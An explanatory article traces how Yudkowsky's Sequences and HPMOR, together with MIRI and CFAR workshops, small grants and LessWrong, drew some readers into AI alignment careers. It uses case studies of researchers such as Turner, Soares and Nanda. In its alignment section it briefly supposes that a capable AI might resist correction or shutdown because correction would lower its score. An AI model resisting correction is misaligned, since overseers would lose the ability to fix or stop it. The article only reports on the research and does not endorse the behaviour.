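# Rationalist writings as a route into machine learning and AI alignment careers

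## The writings, their author and the field they addressed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between 2006 and 2015 he published two very long works online. One is a series of several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI, which readers call the Sequences. The other is a Harry Potter story, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). Some of their readers went on to work in AI, either on making AI systems safe or on building them.

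### The author

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979. He left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never attended high school or university, and taught himself mathematics and computing. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI.

Yudkowsky's record looks thin by the standards of a university department. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in that field usually earn a reputation with a doctorate, papers at the main conferences and methods that other people use. Yudkowsky has no degree. His academic publications deal with theory and philosophy, and are mostly papers for workshops and specialist meetings and chapters in edited books, including two in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume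 on global catastrophic risks. But the standard undergraduate AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses his 2008 proposal for designing AI that stays friendly to people as it learns and changes.

He became more widely known through work published after the readers discussed here had first encountered his writing. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

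### The Sequences

Around 2001 Yudkowsky ran a mailing list for people interested in advanced AI, and its members' reasoning exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to teach them probability theory, failed, and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required. He wanted to create a lasting culture that would keep finding and training AI safety researchers while he returned to research. By this account, recruitment was one purpose of the essays from the start. But this is the community's own retrospective account, covering many years, so the plan may have been less tidy at the time.

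The essays began to appear in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote about one a day for two years. According to LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, about half of the posts belonged to a named series on a common theme, which is why the whole collection is called the Sequences. In March 2015 his institute published an edited selection as a pay-what-you-want ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The announcement, MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), puts the number of posts at around 340, while the contents list in LessWrong's *Rationality* has 333 essays, in 26 sequences and six books.

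| Book | Sequences | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Map and Territory | 4 | What makes a belief rational |
| How to Actually Change Your Mind | 7 | Confirmation bias and motivated thinking |
| The Machine in the Ghost | 3 | Minds, goals and concepts |
| Mere Reality | 6 | Science and the physical world |
| Mere Goodness | 3 | Human values and ethics |
| Becoming Stronger | 3 | The author's own mistakes; self-improvement |

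The central idea is that a belief is a probability, and that evidence should move it by a definite amount. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. Suppose that one of two boxes holds a diamond, and that a blue stamp appears on three quarters of the boxes with diamonds but only a quarter of the empty ones. A stamp on box A then raises the probability that it holds the diamond from 50 to 75 per cent. Yudkowsky has used a similar pair of boxes to distinguish reasoning from what he calls rationalization. If a salesman writes "box A contains the diamond" at the foot of a page and only then fills the page with arguments, he learns nothing about the box, and the arguments cannot change whether his conclusion is right.

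Very little of this is openly about AI, and none of the 26 sequences has AI in its title. The subject comes up mainly in discussions of how a mind can be intelligent without wanting what humans want, why human values are hard to write down, and what Yudkowsky once got wrong about intelligent machines. His longest public argument about AI from those years, a debate with Hanson over how suddenly machine intelligence might overtake human intelligence, went into a separate volume, Hanson and Yudkowsky. How much of the Sequences is about AI depends on how one counts an essay about evolution that is also an argument about machines. Even so, a reader could spend weeks on the collection and think of it as a course in clear thinking.

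*Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2015) takes weeks to read, and Goodreads lists the Kindle edition at 2,101 pages. In the preface, Yudkowsky writes that he sees "a large number of things I did completely wrong".

### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

HPMOR appeared in instalments on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Its 122 chapters cover a single school year in over 660,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and the couple have raised Harry on science. He arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out by experiment how magic works. The chapters introduce ideas from cognitive science, philosophy and scientific method, many of which the Sequences treat at length.

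AI plays no part in the plot. The ending comes closest, when prophecies warn that Harry may destroy the world and his enemy forces him to swear a magical vow never to risk it. The story could also prepare a reader for Yudkowsky's concerns by making a certain kind of person attractive, one who is young, clever, largely unimpressed by authority and convinced that large problems are his to solve. In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky described Harry to his interviewer, Gretta, as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off".

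He also meant the book to bring people to his other work. Chapters pointed readers to his blog, and alongside them he asked for donations and, now and then, for recruits. The economist James Miller, an acquaintance who had given money to the Singularity Institute, called HPMOR an excellent marketing strategy in 2012. He also called the strategy profoundly arrogant, because it assumed that people who became more rational would come to agree with Yudkowsky. (Miller thought that Yudkowsky was right about this.)

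The number of people who have read either work is uncertain. The blog that grew out of the essays had over 15,000 page views a day at its peak, by LessWrong's own figures, but one visitor can account for dozens of those. About 10,000 Goodreads users have marked the ebook as one they want to read, but they may not have read it. The evidence of enthusiasm is firmer for HPMOR. In 2018, 7,278 people gave money to a campaign to print the Russian translation, and the organisers printed about 21,000 copies instead of the planned 1,000. The story also exists in more than a dozen other languages. These figures suggest a readership of at least tens of thousands, but they do not show how many people finished either work.

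### The community and its organisations

In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and comment. It became the meeting place of what people now call the rationalist community, which the EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes as a social and intellectual community interested in probability-based reasoning, cognitive bias and threats to humanity's survival. HPMOR drew people into the community; in a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's readers said they had found the site through the story.

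Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many core members then stopped posting, some because they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and now met in person, others because they had started their own blogs or projects. By 2016 some users had declared the site dead. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and relaunched it with new software. The EA Forum's history of the site adds that the staff were now full-time. In 2018 the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on AI.

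MIRI researched the theory of safe AI and, for much of this period, was the obvious place for readers persuaded by the writings to apply for work. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI and ran in-person workshops on reasoning techniques, some of them jointly with MIRI. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its early members were LessWrong readers, and a good number of them concluded that reducing the danger from AI was among the best uses of money or a career. EA supplied much of what the rationalists lacked, above all donors and university groups.

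The same texts circulated in all of these places. MIRI presented the ebook as an introduction to ideas behind its own work, CFAR and large parts of both communities. The forum post *Read The Sequences* claims that many people doing valuable work in effective altruism first became interested through the Sequences and HPMOR. The post gives no count, and its purpose is to persuade newcomers to read the Sequences.

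Two related bodies of writing reached many of the same people, which makes it harder to credit Yudkowsky alone. Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong contributor, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and drew much of the community's attention there. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an academic book on the risks of advanced AI that draws on Yudkowsky's work.

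### Alignment research, then and now

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. This is difficult because nobody can write down everything people care about, so designers give a system a substitute, such as a score to maximise. A weak system that maximises the score in an unwelcome way is a nuisance, but a much more able one might do serious harm, and might resist correction because correction would lower its score. In an early paper, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to build a system that has no reason to resist when its makers try to change it or shut it down. Capabilities work is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more able, and it employs far more people.

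Around 2010, alignment research hardly existed as an occupation. There are no head counts from that time, but later recollections give an upper limit. One person involved in 2015 recalls that at most thirty people were then researching catastrophic risk from AI. Another estimate is about thirty for 2017, and a press report put the number at about fifty for 2020. The number in 2010 must have been smaller still, and a good part of the group was probably staff and associates of Yudkowsky's institute.

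By 2022, estimates of the technical field ranged from about 100 to 300 full-time researchers, depending on whom the estimator counted. A 2025 tally by organisation gives roughly 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The tally is based on staff pages and informed guesses, and it excludes people who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader suggested that it might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent, because each revision had raised the figures for past years. Training has also expanded, and 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026 alone.

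As the field grew, the same number of recruits mattered less: five a year would have changed a field of thirty people far more than one of a thousand. If the Sequences and HPMOR had a large effect, it should be clearest among people who entered early, some of whom went on to hire and train later entrants.

### What "recruited" can mean

People who say that Yudkowsky's writings recruited someone may mean that the person first encountered the idea of dangerous AI there, or that the writings persuaded the person that the problem was real and deserved their own effort. Some mean that the writings led the person to study mathematics or machine learning instead of, for example, physics or law. Others mean that the writings led the person to a job, which also requires an employer or a funder.

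Different sources can influence different steps in one person's path into the field. A student might read HPMOR at sixteen, enjoy it and forget about AI, until *Superintelligence* persuades her three years later that AI risk is a serious problem. She then takes a master's degree in machine learning, and a laboratory hires her on the strength of her thesis. HPMOR deserves credit for her first exposure but not for her hiring, and its influence on the steps between is unknown. Survey researchers would count her as Yudkowsky's recruit if they asked where she first heard of AI risk, but as Bostrom's if they asked what changed her mind. The reverse also happens, when someone learns of AI risk from a newspaper and takes it seriously only after months of reading the Sequences.

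A new field can recruit people who already have positions, laboratories and doctoral students, or it can persuade people who have none of these and wait for them to qualify. Yudkowsky was poorly placed to recruit established machine learning researchers. He had no degree and no results in their subject, so they had little professional reason to heed him, and his Harry Potter story was unlikely to change that. He did much better with young, technically minded readers, thousands of whom chose to read very large amounts of his writing. Whether this made up for his weak standing among established researchers depends on how many of those readers entered the field, what work they did there, and how many would have come without him.

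## How a reader became a researcher

The route from reader to paid researcher had roughly six steps: reading HPMOR or one of the essays, reading the rest of the Sequences, joining LessWrong, studying mathematics or machine learning, attending a workshop, and winning a grant or a job. Few people took all six in that order. Some read the Sequences first and turned to HPMOR afterwards for examples, and some arrived at a workshop with no earlier interest in AI safety. Nobody counted readers at the early steps, so the evidence for those steps comes from individual accounts. The first counts were made by workshop organisers, who had lists of names and had to report to donors.

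### From the story to the essays

The Sequences are hard to start because they have their own vocabulary, many of the essays rely on earlier ones, and newcomers cannot tell in advance what they would gain from finishing them. HPMOR gave some people a reason to try. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who read the story as a doctoral student, thought it might be the best way to make someone want to read the "initially opaque-seeming" Sequences. He explained that readers see how clearly Harry thinks and wonder what it would be like to think that way themselves. Another reader described the story as a teaser for what a person could do with the skills the Sequences aim to teach.

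The story also puts examples before theory. Turner has compared it to an introductory programming course in which students write programs in a lab before attending lectures on programming language theory. In HPMOR, readers watch Harry guess how magic works and test his guess. When they later read about the same idea in an abstract essay, they already have a scene to connect it to.

Yudkowsky told his readers where they could learn more. Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an article in a fan-run encyclopedia of fan culture, reproduces several of these notes. In the preface on FanFiction.Net, he offered a guide to learning everything the main character knows. In another note, he told readers to read the Sequences on LessWrong, and called the story only a shadow of them. He recommended starting with How to Actually Change Your Mind.

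Many HPMOR readers probably went no further than the story. Yudkowsky told those who still disliked it after chapter 10 to give up, some fans left because they thought it was an advertisement for his institute, and others just enjoyed it. Turner worried about how to convince busy people, especially those who seldom read books, that it was more than a fun read. He had seldom read books himself, and he credited his persistence partly to a "slightly addictive personality". He gave his younger brother, who was about to start college, a custom-printed set, but he thought such a present would be too expensive, and probably too strange, for people he knew less well.

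### Recruiting notices in HPMOR

The Singularity Institute was looking for future researchers well before it could employ many. In February 2011 its representatives told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that one of their activities was "evangelism", which meant interesting more people in the institute's work to help it form a research team later. The institute was also spending about $15,000 a month on a fellows programme that provided room and board and, in some cases, a stipend.

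HPMOR had been running for a year by then. From February 2012 it had its own website, where Yudkowsky published notes alongside the chapters. In them he advertised the Singularity Institute, CFAR and, once, a brand of meal-replacement muffins. He also tied the speed of publication to donations. When someone wanted to give the institute $10,000, he asked for the donor's name so he could work out how close the story was to a new chapter every four days. He offered to credit the donor in front of his "thousands of fanatic readers". His preface on FanFiction.Net linked to open jobs at a related nonprofit.

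The most direct recruitment notice was *Author's Note 119* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published on 10 March 2015, four days before the last chapter of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He wrote that MIRI wanted an executive who could start and run complicated projects, and that it was "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to work on alignment. Elon Musk had recently committed $10 million to research on making AI beneficial, so more money was about to enter the field. Yudkowsky also wrote that it would be hard to explain briefly why a Harry Potter fan fiction was a good way to recruit contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, or why blogging about rationality for two years was a good way to put a nonprofit in a position to make mathematical progress.

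He wrote this after the fact, and people tend to remember their plans as more deliberate than they were. But the 2011 conversation with GiveWell shows that the institute already wanted to turn interested people into researchers, and the job links show that it looked for them partly through HPMOR. The request for mathematicians also suited the audience, because MIRI's research at the time was mostly logic, probability and decision theory, which a talented student could attempt without a laboratory, a large computer or any record in machine learning. It is unknown how many mathematicians answered.

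When HPMOR ended, volunteers arranged more than 20 parties for readers on four continents, and their coordinator put hundreds of readers in touch with one another. He hoped to use the momentum that the story had given the community.

### Joining in and studying

LessWrong mattered most to readers who had nobody nearby to talk to about alignment. Turner's university taught nothing about AI safety, and when he asked two professors interested in AI about alignment, both dismissed it. He planned to work through MIRI's reading list in his spare time. On LessWrong he could ask what to study first, report on what he had read and have stronger mathematicians correct him.

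Another user told Turner that people kept offering to help, found that helping was difficult, and went back to their lives. That user thought the field badly needed people who could start work without supervision. Turner agreed, but thought some people just short of this standard would manage with a little structure. He proposed small groups that would meet for half an hour a week, where each member would set one habit goal and one reading goal. He also wanted someone to warn newcomers how frustrating the work would be, because employers had found that new staff stayed longer when warned.

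Turner had held back from writing to anyone at MIRI because he assumed that they received many excited emails and would think he had not done the reading. These accounts suggest that a persuaded and capable reader could still get no further because they had no one to talk to, and a workshop could provide such a person. The accounts do not show what share of readers dropped out.

### Workshops and camps

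MIRI and CFAR offered several kinds of event, for people at different stages.

| Programme | Years | Usual length | Intended for | People at each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops | 2012–2018 | 2 to 9 days | Mathematicians and computer scientists | 4 to 20 |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 2015–2019 | 2 to 3 weeks | Possible researchers, mainly mathematical | 14 in 2016, 31 in 2019 |
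| AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) | 2018–2020 | 4 to 5 days | Mainly programmers | About 15 |
| Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) | Since 2012 | 10 days to 2 weeks | Mathematically gifted school pupils | About 30 in 2026 |

The research workshops began in November 2012 with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and two people from Google. According to MIRI (2013), they spent a week on how a system could reason about its own beliefs without running into paradoxes like the one in "this sentence is false". They found that using probabilities carefully avoided many of these paradoxes.

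The workshops also worked as long job interviews. Attending one was usually an essential step towards a research post at MIRI. If it went well, the person might do paid contract work and later join full-time. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Nate Soares as a Google employee in December 2013 and May 2014, and as MIRI staff a year later.

In the summer of 2015, MIRI ran six introductory workshops, which its *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes as a way to loosen a "talent bottleneck". About 40 outsiders attended, alongside four regulars from the institute. By the end of 2017, three of the 40, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski, had appeared under MIRI's name in the participant lists. Three is a small number, but MIRI had only six research fellows at the start of 2017. Demski had been coming since 2013, so his affiliation was not entirely due to the 2015 workshops.

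The summer fellows programme gave people longer to make up their minds. CFAR first ran it in 2015, with funding from MIRI. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the following year's attendees, who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. They had four days of CFAR's reasoning exercises and a two-day course on MIRI's research, then worked on research problems together for three days and planned their next steps. By then, MIRI had taken on one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group.

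People who attended were often already interested in alignment, but many had not made a decision or lacked the confidence to act on one. CFAR (2017) reports in its case studies of former participants that Garrabrant was choosing between MIRI and an academic post when he attended, and that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, had assumed he must wait several years before contributing. CFAR picked these cases to illustrate its own impact, so they provide little evidence about the people for whom nothing changed.

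One participant in the 2015 programme doubted that anyone had gained new skills there, and thought that new ideas, persuasion and new acquaintances were more than enough to explain the hires. That is a fair criticism of the programme as training, but the programme could still succeed as recruitment by these means.

AIRCS reached further outside the community. Its participants came largely from fields such as functional programming, a style of programming with close ties to mathematics. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the institute paid for everything, including travel from anywhere in the world and lodging on the California coast. About half the teaching was on rationality and half on alignment. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) said that its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops.

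CFAR (2019) reported that MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates by December 2019. MIRI's research team grew by eight over roughly the same two years. CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research at any organization, and judged that AIRCS had played some real part in nine of these moves. Two of the 12 had since finished their internships, and one had left a full-time job.

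Four months earlier, CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) had given a more cautious account. It reported that eight graduates had new full-time safety jobs, and that about half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. With eight or nine workshops a year, the organisers had filled about 250 places by the end of 2019, which is roughly one job or internship for every 20 places. Some people attended more than once, though, and CFAR expected further results because earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to show their effects.

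These hires are weaker evidence of the influence of Yudkowsky's writings than they first appear, because the organisers welcomed programmers who had never thought about AI safety. A programmer could go from a conference on functional programming to AIRCS and then to MIRI without reading a chapter of HPMOR. Then the writings mattered indirectly, through the institutions that their readers had built and staffed.

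In 2019 CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR thought that workshops had helped cause at least 15 of the 66 careers. Attendance alone doesn't show that a workshop influenced a career, since a person already in the field might attend because colleagues did. CFAR published the estimate while asking for donations, and admitted that neither its staff nor the participants could judge well what would have happened without the workshops.

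MIRI paid Arthur, a programmer who had previously looked for work in France, to do a trial project. He did it well, and MIRI flew him to California for the AIRCS workshop. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he recalled how awkward it was to take part in exercises about his feelings among people who were deciding whether to hire him. MIRI turned him down half a week later. Its recruiter replied publicly that Arthur was a very good programmer, but that he knew too little about AI safety to start straight away and that inviting him had been a gamble. A long-standing LessWrong reader might have had an advantage here over a better programmer.

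The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic. They did not resume, mainly because MIRI had since ended the research programmes it had been hiring for.

SPARC, the most long-term of these efforts, is a free summer camp for the kind of pupil Yudkowsky hoped to reach with HPMOR. Many of its students have scored near the top of national or international mathematics competitions. CFAR ran or supported the camp for years, and some pupils returned as counsellors and later as instructors.

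Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, was a major funder of SPARC. In 2016 it recommended $304,000 over two years, largely because it thought well of several instructors. When it followed this with $560,000, it said it was now especially interested in making pupils more aware of effective altruism. By the time of a $700,000 grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, Open Philanthropy hoped pupils would work on projects related to effective altruism and the long-term future. CFAR also received $340,000 for a European sister camp with about 40 students aged 16 to 19, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*.

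In describing these grants, the funders express hopes about what pupils might do but don't count how many went into AI safety. A pupil who attended at 17 would need most of a decade to finish a doctorate. Open Philanthropy ended its support with a $180,000 "exit grant", according to Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024). The camp has continued. According to *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, an appeal on the charitable fundraising site Manifund, three of the camp's 2026 students had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the teaching now includes AI, with an emphasis on safety.

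### A first grant or post

MIRI could employ only a few people, and many readers had no publications to support an application elsewhere. Small grants helped people in this position to study or do research on their own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from the effective altruism movement, gave out $875,150 in its first round of 2019, including several grants of $10,000 to $30,000 to individuals for this purpose. One recipient planned to learn current AI techniques before starting a doctorate in machine learning.

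Fund managers could not judge such people by the usual academic record. The reasons they give in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) include posts on LessWrong, recommendations from people they trusted and knowing the applicant themselves. One manager expected MIRI staff to assess the quality of the work of three independent researchers, one of whom was his former business partner. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and was also a manager of the fund, recommended a grant to a housemate and disclosed the connection.

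The arrangement helped readers without a relevant degree if the community already knew them, but it was worse for strangers. In supporting another applicant, Habryka argued that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. Time spent on LessWrong could therefore help a career by giving people a reputation among grantmakers, which had little to do with what the Sequences teach.

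### Alex Turner's path

Turner's case is unusually well documented because he wrote about his early steps as he took them. In 2014 he saw a headline about Elon Musk's fear that AI could cause human extinction, rolled his eyes and scrolled on. He graduated from Grinnell College in Iowa in 2016 and began a doctorate in computer science in Oregon.

Turner came across HPMOR in about 2017 and then read the Sequences. They convinced him that alignment was a serious problem, but he did not act on it until he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he bought after HPMOR had inspired him to ask for only science books for Christmas. He wrote soon afterwards that the book had made him see alignment as "basically The Problem". He attributed much of its effect to having to think about the subject for a long time. He also doubted that he could have started with it, because a year earlier he would have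 got stuck on unfamiliar words.

He was then in the second year of his doctorate and worried that he had left it too late to learn the mathematics. He worked through textbooks anyway and reviewed them on LessWrong. In July 2018 he attended a weekend workshop in Berkeley for research interns from MIRI and CHAI. CHAI (2018) lists him among the CHAI participants. One of the MIRI interns was Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI hired the following year.

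That summer Turner worked out a way to limit an AI system's side effects. He wanted an equation for how much the system was changing its surroundings, so that a machine told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop before it did anything drastic. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the machine for actions that change how well it could achieve other goals.

In early 2019 Turner asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money so that he could spend less time teaching and more on this research. The fund gave him $30,000. Habryka admired that Turner had reviewed textbooks in public, asked for advice and tried out his own ideas long before he had covered the recommended mathematics. But Habryka thought that work on side effects was very unlikely to produce much progress on the central problems, and he would probably not have supported the grant if other researchers had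 not endorsed it. Turner went on to publish at leading AI conferences, finish his doctorate and join Google DeepMind.

In this case, reading did lead to a research career, starting with HPMOR. Turner's early account is more trustworthy than most success stories because he wrote it before he had a grant or a job in the field. It also shows how much depended on things other than the rationalist writings. *Superintelligence* turned his concern into a decision, and he had a doctorate and a list of publications by the time DeepMind hired him. He was already training as a computer scientist when he read HPMOR, but it and the Sequences changed the problem he chose to work on.

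One case cannot show how common this was. An unknown number of other doctoral students may have enjoyed the story and gone back to their theses. Turner called his path slow and perhaps unrealistic to recommend to others. It is also unclear whether he would have come to alignment anyway, since a computer science student in the late 2010s had more and more chances to hear about it. Turner credited HPMOR with introducing him to the Sequences, LessWrong, effective altruism and his research area, but he did not know what would have happened if he had read it a year earlier or later.

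While finishing his dissertation, Turner returned to Grinnell to tell computer science students what he wished he had known there. His main advice was to read HPMOR. He said it had made him care about improving the world and correcting his own thinking, though he acknowledged that people could learn both in other ways. The eight people who came asked many questions about effective altruism and none about HPMOR. Turner guessed that perhaps half had at least opened its website.

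## What researchers say brought them in

Many AI safety researchers have explained in blog posts, interviews and podcasts how they came to the field. Some first came across the idea of dangerous AI in Yudkowsky's writings as children or students and acted on it years later. Others changed their plans because of the writings, or were already close to the subject when a LessWrong post or a MIRI workshop brought them into the field. Plenty of their colleagues credit other books or none.

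### First exposure

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that he read LessWrong as a child in about 2010. He felt then that the future would be very good as long as AI did not kill everyone. He mentioned this in passing and did not say that the site led him to his job. He now expects much less of the future even if humans stay in control, and he complained that some rationalists treat worrying mainly about an AI takeover as a test of seriousness.

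Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which means taking a trained neural network apart to find out what procedures it has learned. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* that he got into effective altruism partly through his university society and partly through reading LessWrong and HPMOR when he was much younger. He also said that HPMOR "holds a very special place in my heart".

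Nanda took an indirect route from the reading to the career. He was on the British team for the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, where he grew tired of work that was abstract and not much use. He planned to go into finance, and his online biography lists internships at two trading firms. Fairly late, he decided that the danger from AI seemed important and that he might be able to help. He was unsure, so he set aside a year for internships at several research groups. None of the projects quite suited him, but by the end he believed that the work mattered and that the people doing it had not solved the problem. Then he got the chance to join Anthropic, an AI company, and work with Chris Olah, whom he regards as the founder of his field.

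Nanda said he made many of his decisions because he enjoyed interpretability and seemed to be good at it. He dislikes risk, and having friends who worked on the same problems also made an odd career feel normal, though he added that if all your friends believe something, it is hard to tell whether it is nonsense. When 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, asked how he had achieved so much so early, he put it down mostly to luck. HPMOR came at the start of this path, but by his own account, later events did more to set its direction.

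Two other researchers read Yudkowsky early, but one acted on it sooner than the other. Justin Shovelain was reading him on the mailing list SL4 in about 2003, before the Sequences or HPMOR existed. Shovelain chose university courses that would help him reduce threats to humanity's survival, then gave up a doctorate after joining the Singularity Institute's fellows programme. William Saunders read a lot of rationalist and EA material while studying computer science, but he took a master's degree on something else and worked at Google for a year and a half before he did any safety research. He began with MIRI's summer fellows programme and later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

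### Conviction

In a 2013 post introducing himself on LessWrong, Nate Soares, then a 23-year-old software engineer at Google, said he had come across Yudkowsky's writing three times before he gave it his full attention. In 2008 he read some of the essays on quantum physics on Overcoming Bias and moved on. In 2010 he read all the chapters of HPMOR published so far and followed the links to LessWrong, but "Nothing came of it," he wrote. Early in 2012 he found the physics essays again while checking how well he understood the subject, and again moved on. Late that year LessWrong kept turning up in his web searches, he heard that HPMOR had new chapters, and he finally read the Sequences.

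Soares had taken courses in AI but thought intelligent machines were centuries away. His ambition was to redesign government. When he read the Sequences, he turned almost at once to the problem of AI instead. He wrote that he had needed no convincing, because he had never considered the problem before.

In a longer essay, *On saving the world*, Soares explained where the ambition came from. He grew up in a village of about 1,200 people. At fourteen he learned how the American government works, was appalled, and decided to try to save the world. He studied economics and computer science, attempted three start-ups, worked on a book about reforming government and built a website to teach clear thinking. People kept rejecting his ideas before he had finished explaining them, so he recognised that Yudkowsky was covering seemingly irrelevant subjects in the Sequences to keep readers from dismissing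 the main argument when they reached it. This similarity to his own efforts, more than anything else, made him pay attention.

He then tried to work out from scratch what the world most needed. He knew he was biased towards Yudkowsky's view because Yudkowsky had introduced him to the subject. He spent months reading and weighing the evidence, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions. MIRI invited him to become a research associate, and about a year later he was a full-time research fellow who had written or co-written twelve papers.

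Soares is a strong example of a reader whom the Sequences turned towards AI. By the time he read them, he had wanted for almost ten years to solve the largest problem he could find, and he already had the training to be useful. HPMOR had no effect on him in 2010, though it may have helped him recognise the site two years later.

### A push for people already close

John Wentworth knew about the rationalist community and AI safety at university but gave them little thought. He then spent five years as a data scientist and became interested in agency, meaning what it takes for something to have goals and act on them. In 2018 he left his job at a start-up. The same year Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts that closely resembled parts of Wentworth's own research. He went to MIRI's summer fellows programme and then won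 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Ramana Kumar was also already working in a related field when he learned about alignment from the Sequences. He was doing a doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should, and that training suited MIRI's research. He applied to one of MIRI's workshops, made many contacts there and began a collaboration that won a grant. DeepMind was setting up a safety team at about that time and took him on in its second round of hiring.

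### Sonia Joseph

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14. She loved it and read it four times in her teens, Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek (*Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, 2023). On her website, Joseph now describes herself as a researcher at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where she leads the company's interpretability community. She is also a doctoral candidate at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

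Much of Sonia Joseph's research is on models that process images and video. She created Prisma, a free software toolkit for examining how these models work internally. A more recent paper, listed on Mila's page *Sonia Joseph*, examines what video models represent about the physical world. She and her co-authors argue that this matters because a machine that misjudges force or contact can cause irreversible damage.

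Joseph later publicly criticised the rationalist community. Huet opened her article with Joseph's teenage reading, then described a wider world of tech-industry thinking, money, zealotry and alleged abuse. She was writing just after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business had embarrassed effective altruism.

Joseph criticised the community but stayed in the field and on LessWrong. She describes the subject of her doctorate there as "multimodal interpretability and alignment", and has used the site to ask other researchers about their methods. Nanda co-wrote two of her 2025 papers, so a researcher can object to the community and still share a research agenda with some of its members.

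She is a critic of Yudkowsky with little reason to flatter him, so her statement that she loved HPMOR is more credible than the same statement from one of his friends. It is less clear how much HPMOR influenced her choice of career, since many teenagers who like science also like HPMOR. Her work at Meta is also only partly the kind of research Yudkowsky was recruiting for.

### Other ways in

In the early 2020s an interviewer asked eleven AI safety researchers, including Turner, Wentworth, Kumar, Shovelain and Saunders, how they had entered the field. All eleven knew at least something of effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them. But when they talked about reading that had influenced their decision, three named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and three named material from 80,000 Hours. The other six researchers took these paths:

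| Researcher | Early influences | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ondrej Bajgar | *The AI Revolution*, an article on the blog Wait But Why | Machine learning at IBM, then Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Stephen Casper | A university EA club and *Superintelligence* | A switch from biology to statistics and machine learning |
| Scott Emmons | Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | A doctorate at Berkeley |
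| Vael Gates | An interest in models of the mind, which led to CHAI | First contact with EA, rationality and AI safety, through CHAI |
| Dan Hendrycks | Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, then an acquaintance's advice to go into AI | A doctorate at Berkeley |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours | A doctorate at New York University, with more safety work as it went on |

The interviewer gave each person only a short paragraph, so some of the six may have read HPMOR without mentioning it. The interviewer also warned that the eleven were not a random sample. Even so, the list helps correct the idea that everyone in the field came to it through Yudkowsky. Gates went in the opposite direction, from a research group to the rationalist community.

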